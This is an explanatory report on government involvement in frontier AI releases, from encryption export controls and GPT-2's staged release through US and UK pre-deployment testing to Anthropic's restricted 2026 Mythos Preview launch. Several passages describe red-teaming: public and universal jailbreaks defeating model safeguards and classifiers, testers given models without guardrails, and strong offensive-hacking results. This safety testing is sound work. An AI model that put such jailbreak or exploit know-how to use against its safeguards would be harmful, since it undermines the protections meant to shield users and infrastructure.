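# Whether frontier AI releases have become government-coordinated events

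## What an ordinary software launch is, and what government coordination would mean

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable in existence when it is released. Only a few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. Until 2026, each company decided for itself when to release a model, to whom, and whether to withdraw it. During 2026 the US government became involved in those decisions, most visibly in June, when an export-control order took Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline three days after their launch. Whether companies and governments now arrange frontier releases together in general is harder to say, and depends on what counts as an arrangement.

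### Hosted models and downloadable ones

A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the training process sets. A company can let other people use that file in two ways. The first is to keep it on servers that the company controls. Customers then use the model over the internet, either by typing into a chat app or by having their own software send requests through a programming interface (an API). Because the weights never leave those servers, the company can limit the model to certain accounts or countries, change it overnight, or switch it off for everybody.

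The second way is to publish the weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines, alter it and pass it on. Nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model, because the copies remain even if the company removes the file from its website. A government can end access to a hosted model by ordering the company to withdraw it, but with an open-weight model that order is too late by the first day because people already have copies.

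### An ordinary launch

Suppose a small firm has a new version of its photo-editing program nearly ready. Its own staff try it first, which developers call alpha testing. A few hundred invited customers then use it in a private beta, and the firm may follow that with a public beta open to anyone who asks. The developers fix what the testers find and settle on a release candidate, the version that will ship unless a serious problem turns up. The last stage is general availability, when any customer can use the product.

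Even then, the firm may not release the new version to everyone on the same day. In a phased rollout, it offers the update to 1 percent of users, watches the crash reports for a day or two, and then expands to 10 percent and later to everyone. If something breaks, the firm stops the rollout and restores the old version.

In an ordinary launch, the vendor decides when to release the product, who receives it, and whether to withdraw it later. An app store can hold up an update for its own review, a large customer can ask for a delay, and the vendor must obey the same privacy and consumer laws as any other business. But the vendor does not need any official's agreement to ship, and usually no official knows the release date.

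AI companies launch their products in much the same way, though they tend to call a private beta a "limited preview" or "early access". The organisations chosen to get a model before the public are called trusted partners. A staged release means giving a model first to a small group, or in a weaker form, and to everyone later, if at all. The photo firm runs a beta to find bugs, whereas an AI company may hold back a model that works well because it worries about what some customers would do with it. As long as the company chooses the stages, a staged release is as much its own decision as any beta, and a short list of early users is not in itself a sign that a government was involved in the launch.

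### Six levels of government involvement

Governments can be involved in a launch to different degrees. Suppose a hypothetical company, Larch, plans to release a new hosted model to all customers on 1 March.

| Level | What happens at Larch |
|---|---|
| None | Larch launches on 1 March. Officials read about it in the news. |
| Notice | In February Larch tells the Commerce Department the date and sends a summary of what the model can do. |
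| Testing | Larch gives a government laboratory access in February. The testers report that the model is very good at finding security holes in software. Larch reads the report and decides what to do about it. |
| Request | An official who has seen the results asks Larch to wait until 1 April. No law obliges Larch to agree. |
| Say over recipients | Larch proposes to start with forty partners. Officials go through the list, strike off two names and add the operator of a power grid. |
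| Order | Larch receives a letter with legal force that forbids it to serve the model to foreign customers. If it carries on, it breaks the law. |

Notice and testing inform the government but leave all three decisions with Larch. If the testers find something alarming, Larch may well postpone the launch, but it would have done the same if its own staff had found the problem. Larch keeps control of the decisions only if it is free to launch before the testers finish. If it has to wait for a result, officials control the date, and the arrangement belongs higher up the scale even if everyone involved still calls it testing.

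When an official makes a request about one of the three decisions, Larch still formally decides everything, but it can only guess what would happen if it refused. The same government may be a customer, or may hold powers over exports that it has not yet used. This makes requests the hardest level to judge from outside. A company that agrees to wait may have wanted to wait anyway, or may have thought it had no choice, and its press release will probably read the same in either case.

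When officials add and remove names, they make part of the second decision themselves, even if Larch volunteered to show them the list. An order leaves the company no choice on the point it covers, except whether to go to court. It may cover only one point, as in the example, where the letter removes Larch's foreign customers but leaves the March date unchanged. A launch can involve several levels at once, in which case the highest one counts. A government can also skip levels, for example by issuing an order about a model it has never tested.

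"Coordination" best describes the middle of this scale. A ministry that orders a company to stop a release isn't coordinating with it in the ordinary sense, but such an order belongs on the scale because it is the clearest case of a company losing control of the release decision.

Governments also react to launches, which is different from being involved in them. If an attorney general sues Larch in the autumn because the model gave someone dangerous advice, or a legislative committee summons its chief executive, officials are dealing with the results of a release that Larch decided on alone. This happens in every industry. Some government actions after a launch still count as involvement in the release. An order to take a model offline in its first week counts because it takes the third decision away from the company, but a fine over the same model does not.

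### How drugs and cars reach the market

Drug makers in the United States need government permission before they can sell a new drug. According to the Food and Drug Administration's guide *New Drug Application (NDA)*, every new drug since 1938 has had an approved application before it went on sale. The agency's reviewers decide whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and whether its label and manufacturing methods are acceptable. The *New drugs* section of the U.S. Code bars anyone from bringing a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect. Most important here, a drug stays off the market if the agency does nothing.

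For cars the default is the opposite. The manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles, according to its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026). The manufacturer must take "reasonable care" in certifying. NHTSA has tested vehicles for compliance after certification since 1968, and a violation can cost a manufacturer up to $27,168. In terms of the three decisions, a car maker chooses its own release date and buyers, but if cars it has sold turn out to have a safety defect, it must notify the owners and provide a remedy.

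Most software needs no government approval or certificate. The exceptions are programs that are part of something already regulated, such as a medical device or an aircraft. In *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the Associated Press contrasted AI models with cars, which government researchers crash into walls before publishing the data and setting national standards. AI companies share details of their models with the government under voluntary agreements.

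In the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared a planned review of frontier models to FDA drug approval. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, objected that companies would not have had to submit anything under that plan, and that the FDA does not set aside its approval rules because drug makers might find them inconvenient. The objection is a good one, because drug approval is by definition mandatory. By July, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was ruling out formal licensing altogether, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). On paper, then, a frontier model reaches the market more like a car than a drug, though its maker has no federal safety standards to certify it against.

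### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The main American precedent for government control over software releases is the regulation of encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read them. During the Cold War the US government put encryption on its list of munitions, and companies needed a licence from the State Department to export it. The rules applied only to exports. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that no statute restricted the use of encryption inside the country.

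Much of the argument was about key length, measured in bits. An attacker with no better method can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38, far too many to search. In the early 1990s the State Department generally let companies export commercial encryption with 40-bit keys, and it made exceptions for some stronger products for banks or US-controlled subsidiaries.

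The first well-known conflict was over Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Phil Zimmermann, a software consultant in Colorado, published it in June 1991. Someone put it on the internet, and people in London and Moscow soon had copies. Customs agents visited Zimmermann in February 1993 to ask about the "export" of the program, according to Reason's *Code Blues* (1994). He remained under criminal investigation for three years. Prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996 and declined to give their reasons, according to *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), from the engineers' society IEEE. As with an open-weight model today, officials could pursue PGP's author but could not recall the copies people already had.

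The case also showed that export law is an awkward fit for something easy to copy. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for another programmer's lawsuit, Zimmermann described how MIT Press printed the complete PGP source code as a book in March 1995, in a typeface that a scanner could read. The publisher had asked the State Department in January whether export controls covered the book, and still had no answer when he made the statement. He added that in a separate case, the government treated source code in a printed book as public but essentially the same code on a floppy disk as a defense article.

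Companies with products to sell could not behave like Zimmermann, so they made two versions. The web browser Netscape Navigator had 128-bit keys in its domestic edition and 40-bit keys in its international one. The strong edition was hard enough to get that many Americans used the weak one too, so the limit on exports also reduced Americans' security. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at a French state institute, used a network of 120 computers to try the keys and read a message encrypted by the international version. Garfinkel, in *Netscape security encryption is cracked*, reported Netscape's earlier estimate that this would take a top-of-the-line personal computer about six months. At that rate, a 56-bit key would have taken about 33,000 years. Garfinkel also quoted Jim Bidzos, whose company RSA Data Security had invented the browser's encryption method. Bidzos said officials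 had set the 40-bit limit in 1992 and were supposed to review it every year, but never had.

The government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in steps. In November 1996, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) set the terms for moving commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, whose export rules were milder. Exporters could now ship 56-bit products if they promised to develop, within two years, a "key recovery" system that would give the authorities access to the keys. They still could not escape the controls by showing that foreigners already sold equally good products. The order justified controlling encryption software by its "functional capacity", meaning what the program does, rather than any information it conveys. That wording was a response to critics who said that source code is speech and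 that requiring a licence to publish it amounts to censorship. Federal courts were divided on that question.

In 1998 the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products that had undergone a one-time review, except for exports to embargoed countries. That year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, showed that a machine costing about $250,000 could break a 56-bit key in days. The decisive change came in January 2000, when companies were allowed to export encryption of any key length to non-government customers after a technical review. The only countries excluded were seven that Washington classed as supporters of terrorism, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *U.S. Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000). Netscape soon offered its 128-bit browser worldwide in 23 languages, according to InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International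 with Strong-Encryption Browser*.

The export rules of the early 1990s rank at the top of the six-level scale, because exporting strong encryption without a licence was a crime. They restricted who could receive the software but let companies choose their launch dates at home. The technical review of 2000 was milder but still compulsory, and it could still delay a launch abroad. An exporter ordinarily had to wait 30 days after filing, until the government generally lifted the wait for 23 countries that October. For most open-source code, the exporter only had to notify the bureau by sending it a copy of the code, or the code's internet address, by the time of export.

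The reform also ended a rule that required foreign nationals working for American firms to have an export licence to work on encryption, even inside the United States.

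## 2019 to 2025: companies stage their releases and governments begin to test models

### GPT-2

OpenAI carried out the first well-known staged release of a language model in 2019, on its own initiative. On 14 February it announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could continue coherently for a page or more, but only about half of its attempts were reasonable, even on familiar topics such as Brexit. It sometimes made factual errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

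In 2019, AI laboratories often published model weights along with their papers. OpenAI instead published only a small version of its model, about 8 percent of the full size, and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might misuse the model to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Over the next nine months, it published the model in four sizes.

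| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Everyone |
| May | 355 million | Everyone; selected partners also got the two larger versions |
| August | 774 million | Everyone |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Everyone |

Before each step, OpenAI considered how people were using the smaller versions, how close other groups were to building their own, and what its partners had found. By August four universities and research centres were studying the full model. A team at Cornell, for example, tested how convincing people found its text, and one at the Middlebury Institute looked at how terrorists could use it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the process, says the company also wanted to let the public get used to mistrusting what they read.

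OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 could not delay access to similar models for long. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. By November, other organisations had released larger models. OpenAI completed the staged release anyway, partly to give later developers a full example of one.

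When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but had found no actual cases. The Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI became more willing to publish because the Cornell team found that readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, hardly more than the 6.72 they gave text from the version already available.

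The finding about misuse is weaker than it sounds. Until November the public had only the smaller versions, so people had little opportunity to misuse the full model, and OpenAI could not monitor what they did with the weights they downloaded. The finding is equally consistent with staging having worked and with the model never having been very dangerous.

Some researchers called the staged release of GPT-2 a publicity stunt from the start. Announcing that the model was too dangerous to publish attracted more attention than publishing it would have. In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, questioned whether GPT-2 deserved the fanfare. By then, his own institute had adopted a similar staged release for Grover, a comparable model it built with the University of Washington.

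No government took part in these decisions. OpenAI had urged governments in February to monitor the spread and capabilities of such systems more systematically, and it testified in Congress about synthetic media that summer, but it chose the dates and partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, warned that outside auditors in such an arrangement may withhold unflattering results if the company can end their access. It proposed that a neutral third party decide who gets a model early.

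### GPT-3, ChatGPT and the Italian block

In June 2020 OpenAI opened a private beta of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. Approved applicants could send requests to the model on OpenAI's servers. Others joined a waiting list, which the company dropped in November 2021 for customers in supported countries. This time OpenAI did not publish the weights, so it could still cut off a customer's access.

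On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT free to anyone with an account. The company called it a research preview but did not use a waiting list or start with a small group, and ChatGPT had a million users within five days. It was the most consequential AI launch up to that time and one of the least staged, and no government is known to have been involved.

Italy's government was the first to force a change in access. On 31 March 2023 the country's data protection authority, the Garante, announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check.

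For four weeks, an order from the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, in effect decided whether Italians could use ChatGPT, much as an order to withdraw a product would. Italy had played no part in the release. The Garante issued the order four months after the launch, under a privacy law that applies to any business, and did not base it on how capable the model was.

### The White House commitments and the reporting duty

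By the summer of 2023 the US government wanted companies to test their models before release. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

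In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised that staff and outsiders would attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, for all major public releases of new models. The tests would cover areas including biological weapons and hacking. The companies also promised to protect unreleased weights, share information about risks with one another and with governments, and publish a report on each significant new model. These commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

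The outside testers did not have to be government officials, and no company promised to show a model to the government before launch or to wait for its opinion. The White House presented the commitments as a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended to keep them until such rules took effect.

Three months later, on 30 October 2023, President Biden created a legal duty to report by signing Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing or planning to develop the most powerful models. The reports had to cover training activities, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. The legal basis was the Defense Production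 Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president make demands of private industry for national defence. The law firm Covington wrote in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the requirements might not affect most AI systems.

Until the department set its own technical conditions, the order covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. By a common rule of thumb, the number of training operations is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers divide text. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the general threshold. No model on the market in October 2023 was known to exceed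 that threshold.

The order ranks as notice on the six-level scale. Officials would learn about a model, possibly while it was still in training, but the order gave them no power to delay its release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports but never finalised it. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

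### Britain asks for early access

In May 2023 British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and got each to agree to let government officials test new models before release. He announced in June that the companies would give "early or priority access" to their models. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes how his staff then had to work out what that meant.

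The British first asked for the models' weights. The companies refused, because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments would have asked for them too. The British dropped the request when they realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. But the models would stay on the companies' computers, where employees might watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. The companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. The testers kept classified information out of their questions. For instance, they could ask about a harmless virus and infer from the answers how much help a model would give with a dangerous one.

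That November, Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, which produced an agreement on testing. He also turned his testing team into the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), with £100 million in public funding. In its *Fourth progress report*, UK AISI wrote that it had since tested an unnamed frontier model before deployment. The model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, which TIME later identified as one of the models the institute had tested before launch. Two people with knowledge of the test told the magazine that it had revealed no significant new risks.

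In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given UK AISI the access it had requested to their latest models. At a second summit that month, in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Because the companies were to set the thresholds themselves, the pledge left the decision to release with them.

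### The American agreements of August 2024

After Executive Order 14110, the United States had set up its own AI Safety Institute (US AISI) within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its budget was about a tenth of the British institute's. On 29 August 2024, US AISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first of their kind between the American government and AI companies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute was to receive major new models from each company before and after public release, then suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart.

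The agreements were memorandums of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding. The announcement did not mention any power to stop or postpone a launch. These agreements made American testing a regular practice, and a further round followed in May 2026.

### What the testers did in late 2024

The two institutes had signed a cooperation agreement in April 2024, and that autumn they tested two models together. The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October. The second was OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering and was released on 5 December. The institutes say only that they had access for "a limited period" before each launch, and they gave each company their findings before the release.

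For many of the tests, the staff set the model up as an agent that could use software tools as well as write text. Their program sent the model a task and a list of tools. The model replied with a command, the program ran it on an isolated virtual computer and returned the output, and this repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. Staff first practised on a separate set of tasks so that faults in their prompts would not lower the scores.

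In the hacking tests, the model had to find a "flag", usually a random string of characters hidden in a target system. US AISI took 40 challenges from public competitions for security professionals. UK AISI used 47. Experts had written 32 of these privately, partly to make the solutions less likely to appear in a model's training data. In the o1 test, each model had ten attempts at each US AISI challenge, which counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the records of o1's attempts.

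The institutes compared each new model with models already on the market. The main results below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best model it was compared with | o1 | Best model it was compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
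| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The machine-learning score runs from 0 (no improvement) to 100 (the best improvement humans had achieved). An "apprentice" in the British tests has one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience.

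Most of these differences are too small to mean much. o1 solved 18 of the 40 public challenges, or 45 percent, and the best of the other models solved 14. In their full report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) put the standard error of that score at 8 percentage points. The upgraded Claude model's score on the British apprentice-level tasks rose from 36 percent in the first round to 46 percent in the second, but there were only 13 tasks at that level, so one or two of them could account for the difference.

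The five models in the o1 test fell short of expert hackers. None of them solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. The early version of o1 had trouble using its tools, and the testers warned that a better-adjusted version might score higher.

US AISI tested the models on biology with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Claude scored significantly below human experts in most categories, but with access to bioinformatics software it outscored them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 performed about as well as the best of the other models. UK AISI ran its own biology tests but did not publish the findings.

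The testers also tried to jailbreak Claude, that is, to get it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Publicly available jailbreaks worked in most cases on the version that US AISI tested, and UK AISI found that it could routinely get around the safeguards. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness.

No score counted as a pass or a fail. In the full report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as showing whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release". The public saw the results four weeks after Claude's launch and 13 days after o1's. NIST's summaries mention no change that either company made in response. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), its launch report on the model's capabilities and risks, mentions the government tests but not their results.

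### DeepSeek R1

On the day Trump rescinded the reporting duty, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model whose scores in mathematics and programming were close to o1's. Its licence let anyone use, alter and redistribute the model. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI companies would need as many of its chips as expected.

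Governments responded quickly, mostly by restricting DeepSeek's app. On 30 January, Italy's Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Taiwan and Australia barred government bodies from using its products, and South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February. None of these measures could recall the model's published weights. By 29 January, Microsoft was offering R1 on its own cloud service, so a customer could use the model without sending any data to DeepSeek.

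The American testing agreements did not cover DeepSeek, and Executive Order 14110 would have done little to constrain a company in China even if it had remained in force. American officials had no part in R1's release. The Commerce Department's testing office published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models at the end of September, eight months later.

### Longer tests in 2025

Both testing institutes continued after the change in politics, but under new names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Their work with the companies also went deeper than it had in late 2024, and now focused on breaking safeguards so that the companies could fix them.

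In May 2025, UK AISI began trying to break OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. It continued through the July launch of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and the August launch of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes roughly weekly meetings and unusually deep access. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the systems that monitor for dangerous requests. It also turned off the system that would normally have banned their accounts.

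The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on a broad range of forbidden requests. They submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI retrained some of its monitoring systems, changed how it enforced its rules, and corrected product settings that had allowed harmful material through unchecked. By the end, UK AISI judged the full set of protections substantially stronger. Developing a successful attack now took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

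CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent itself. Early access helped it understand how the system was built, but it carried out its attacks on the released product. It found two flaws that, in certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Its demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

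Anthropic gave both institutes similar access for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, including models with no protections and several early versions of its classifiers, the filters that detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found weaknesses before and after deployment. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because patching only that attack would have left similar ones possible.

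These accounts come from the companies, which had good reason to present the cooperation as a success. But unlike the published summaries of the 2024 tests, they describe specific faults and fixes.

### Whether any test moved a launch date

No government test is publicly known to have moved the launch date of a frontier model between 2019 and 2025. The clearest case is the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released after receiving the institutes' initial findings, even though both institutes had been able to defeat the safeguards they tested. In 2025 OpenAI described the British work on its biological safeguards as a continuing collaboration not tied to any single launch. CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent after the product was already out, so they could not have delayed its launch.

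If anything, competition left testers less time. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relayed an April 2025 Financial Times report that testers had only days to examine OpenAI's o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. The report concerned safety testers in general, including those outside government, but it shows that OpenAI controlled the schedule.

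A release could still have been postponed without public notice. TIME noted that UK AISI often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. The institute also depended on the companies' goodwill, because under the voluntary agreements a company that disliked the testers' demands could stop sending them models. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told the magazine that this kind of relationship was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system, and that the institute might press harder for access to model weights if it came to need them.

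## April and May 2026: Claude Mythos Preview is released only to selected organisations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not plan to sell it to the public. Instead, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Later that month it wanted to add about 70 more organisations, and the White House objected.

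### What the model could do

Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February and soon had it look for zero-days, flaws that a program's own developers do not know about. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had hit five million times without catching it. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Developers had patched the flaws in all three examples by the time of the announcement.

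Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also reports results on standard tests. Cybench is a set of hacking challenges from public competitions, similar to those on which o1 scored 45 percent in late 2024. Anthropic ran 35 of the challenges, and Mythos Preview solved each one on all ten attempts, so the test is now too easy to be informative. In CyberGym, a model has to reproduce a known weakness in a real open-source program from a description of it. With one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded on 83 percent, compared with 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

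The most striking improvement was in writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to carry out an attack. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits for the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then built a formal test from 50 categories of Firefox crashes. The model had to use one of these crashes to read a secret and copy it elsewhere, and Mythos Preview did so reliably over 250 trials. But nearly all its successes relied on the same two bugs. The test also left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so it doesn't show that the model could have broken into an ordinary user's browser.

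UK AISI had access to the model before its release. According to its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. UK AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial exploration to full takeover, which UK AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

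The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly protected networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulation of an attack on industrial equipment. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six.

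### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company named eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Many of them had already been using the model for several weeks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

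The selected organisations could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. Anthropic expected them to search their own code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and carry out practice attacks on their own systems. They could also scan open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which the organisations would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Participants were to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

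Under Glasswing, Anthropic's main protection against misuse was choosing who got the model. Automated monitors checked for misuse, such as building a computer worm, but did not block anything. Defenders often need to do what attackers do, for example writing an exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious. For a general release, Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses and many of the ambiguous ones.

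Despite that protection, a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic said later in April that it was investigating.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

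Anthropic gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, and the figures show how reliable such totals are. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094, or 62 percent of those checked, were as serious as the model had estimated. If that rate holds for all 6,202, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

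Fixing the bugs was much slower than finding them. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious bugs to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. The normal 90-day period for fixing a reported flaw had not yet ended, and Anthropic may have missed some patches released without a public notice. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

At the launch, some open-source developers argued that the world would be safer if every defender could use Mythos Preview, not only the partners Anthropic had picked (Fortune, 2026). A wider release would have uncovered more flaws, but it would also have given attackers the same model when maintainers could not keep up with the flaws they already knew about. The argument for wider access is stronger for companies that fix their own code. Anthropic's business customers used a weaker, publicly available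 model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

### What officials knew, and who made the decision

Anthropic was talking to the government well before the launch. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by 29 March the company was privately warning senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks in 2026 much more likely. Anthropic briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services, and the Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access* reports that a company official told Bloomberg these briefings covered everything the model could do, in both attack and defence.

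The Star's *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) reported, citing CNBC, that about a week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of several technology companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, about the security of their models. On launch day, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met Wall Street leaders in Washington and urged them to use Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in their own systems.

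None of this shows that officials decided to withhold the model. Anthropic presented the decision as its own and stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, had not required it. A draft announcement that leaked from a badly configured website in late March, before the launch, already included a plan to begin with a small group and give defenders a head start, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. Anthropic may have begun briefing officials before it wrote the draft, so they could have influenced the plan, but nothing in Nolan's account suggests that it came from them.

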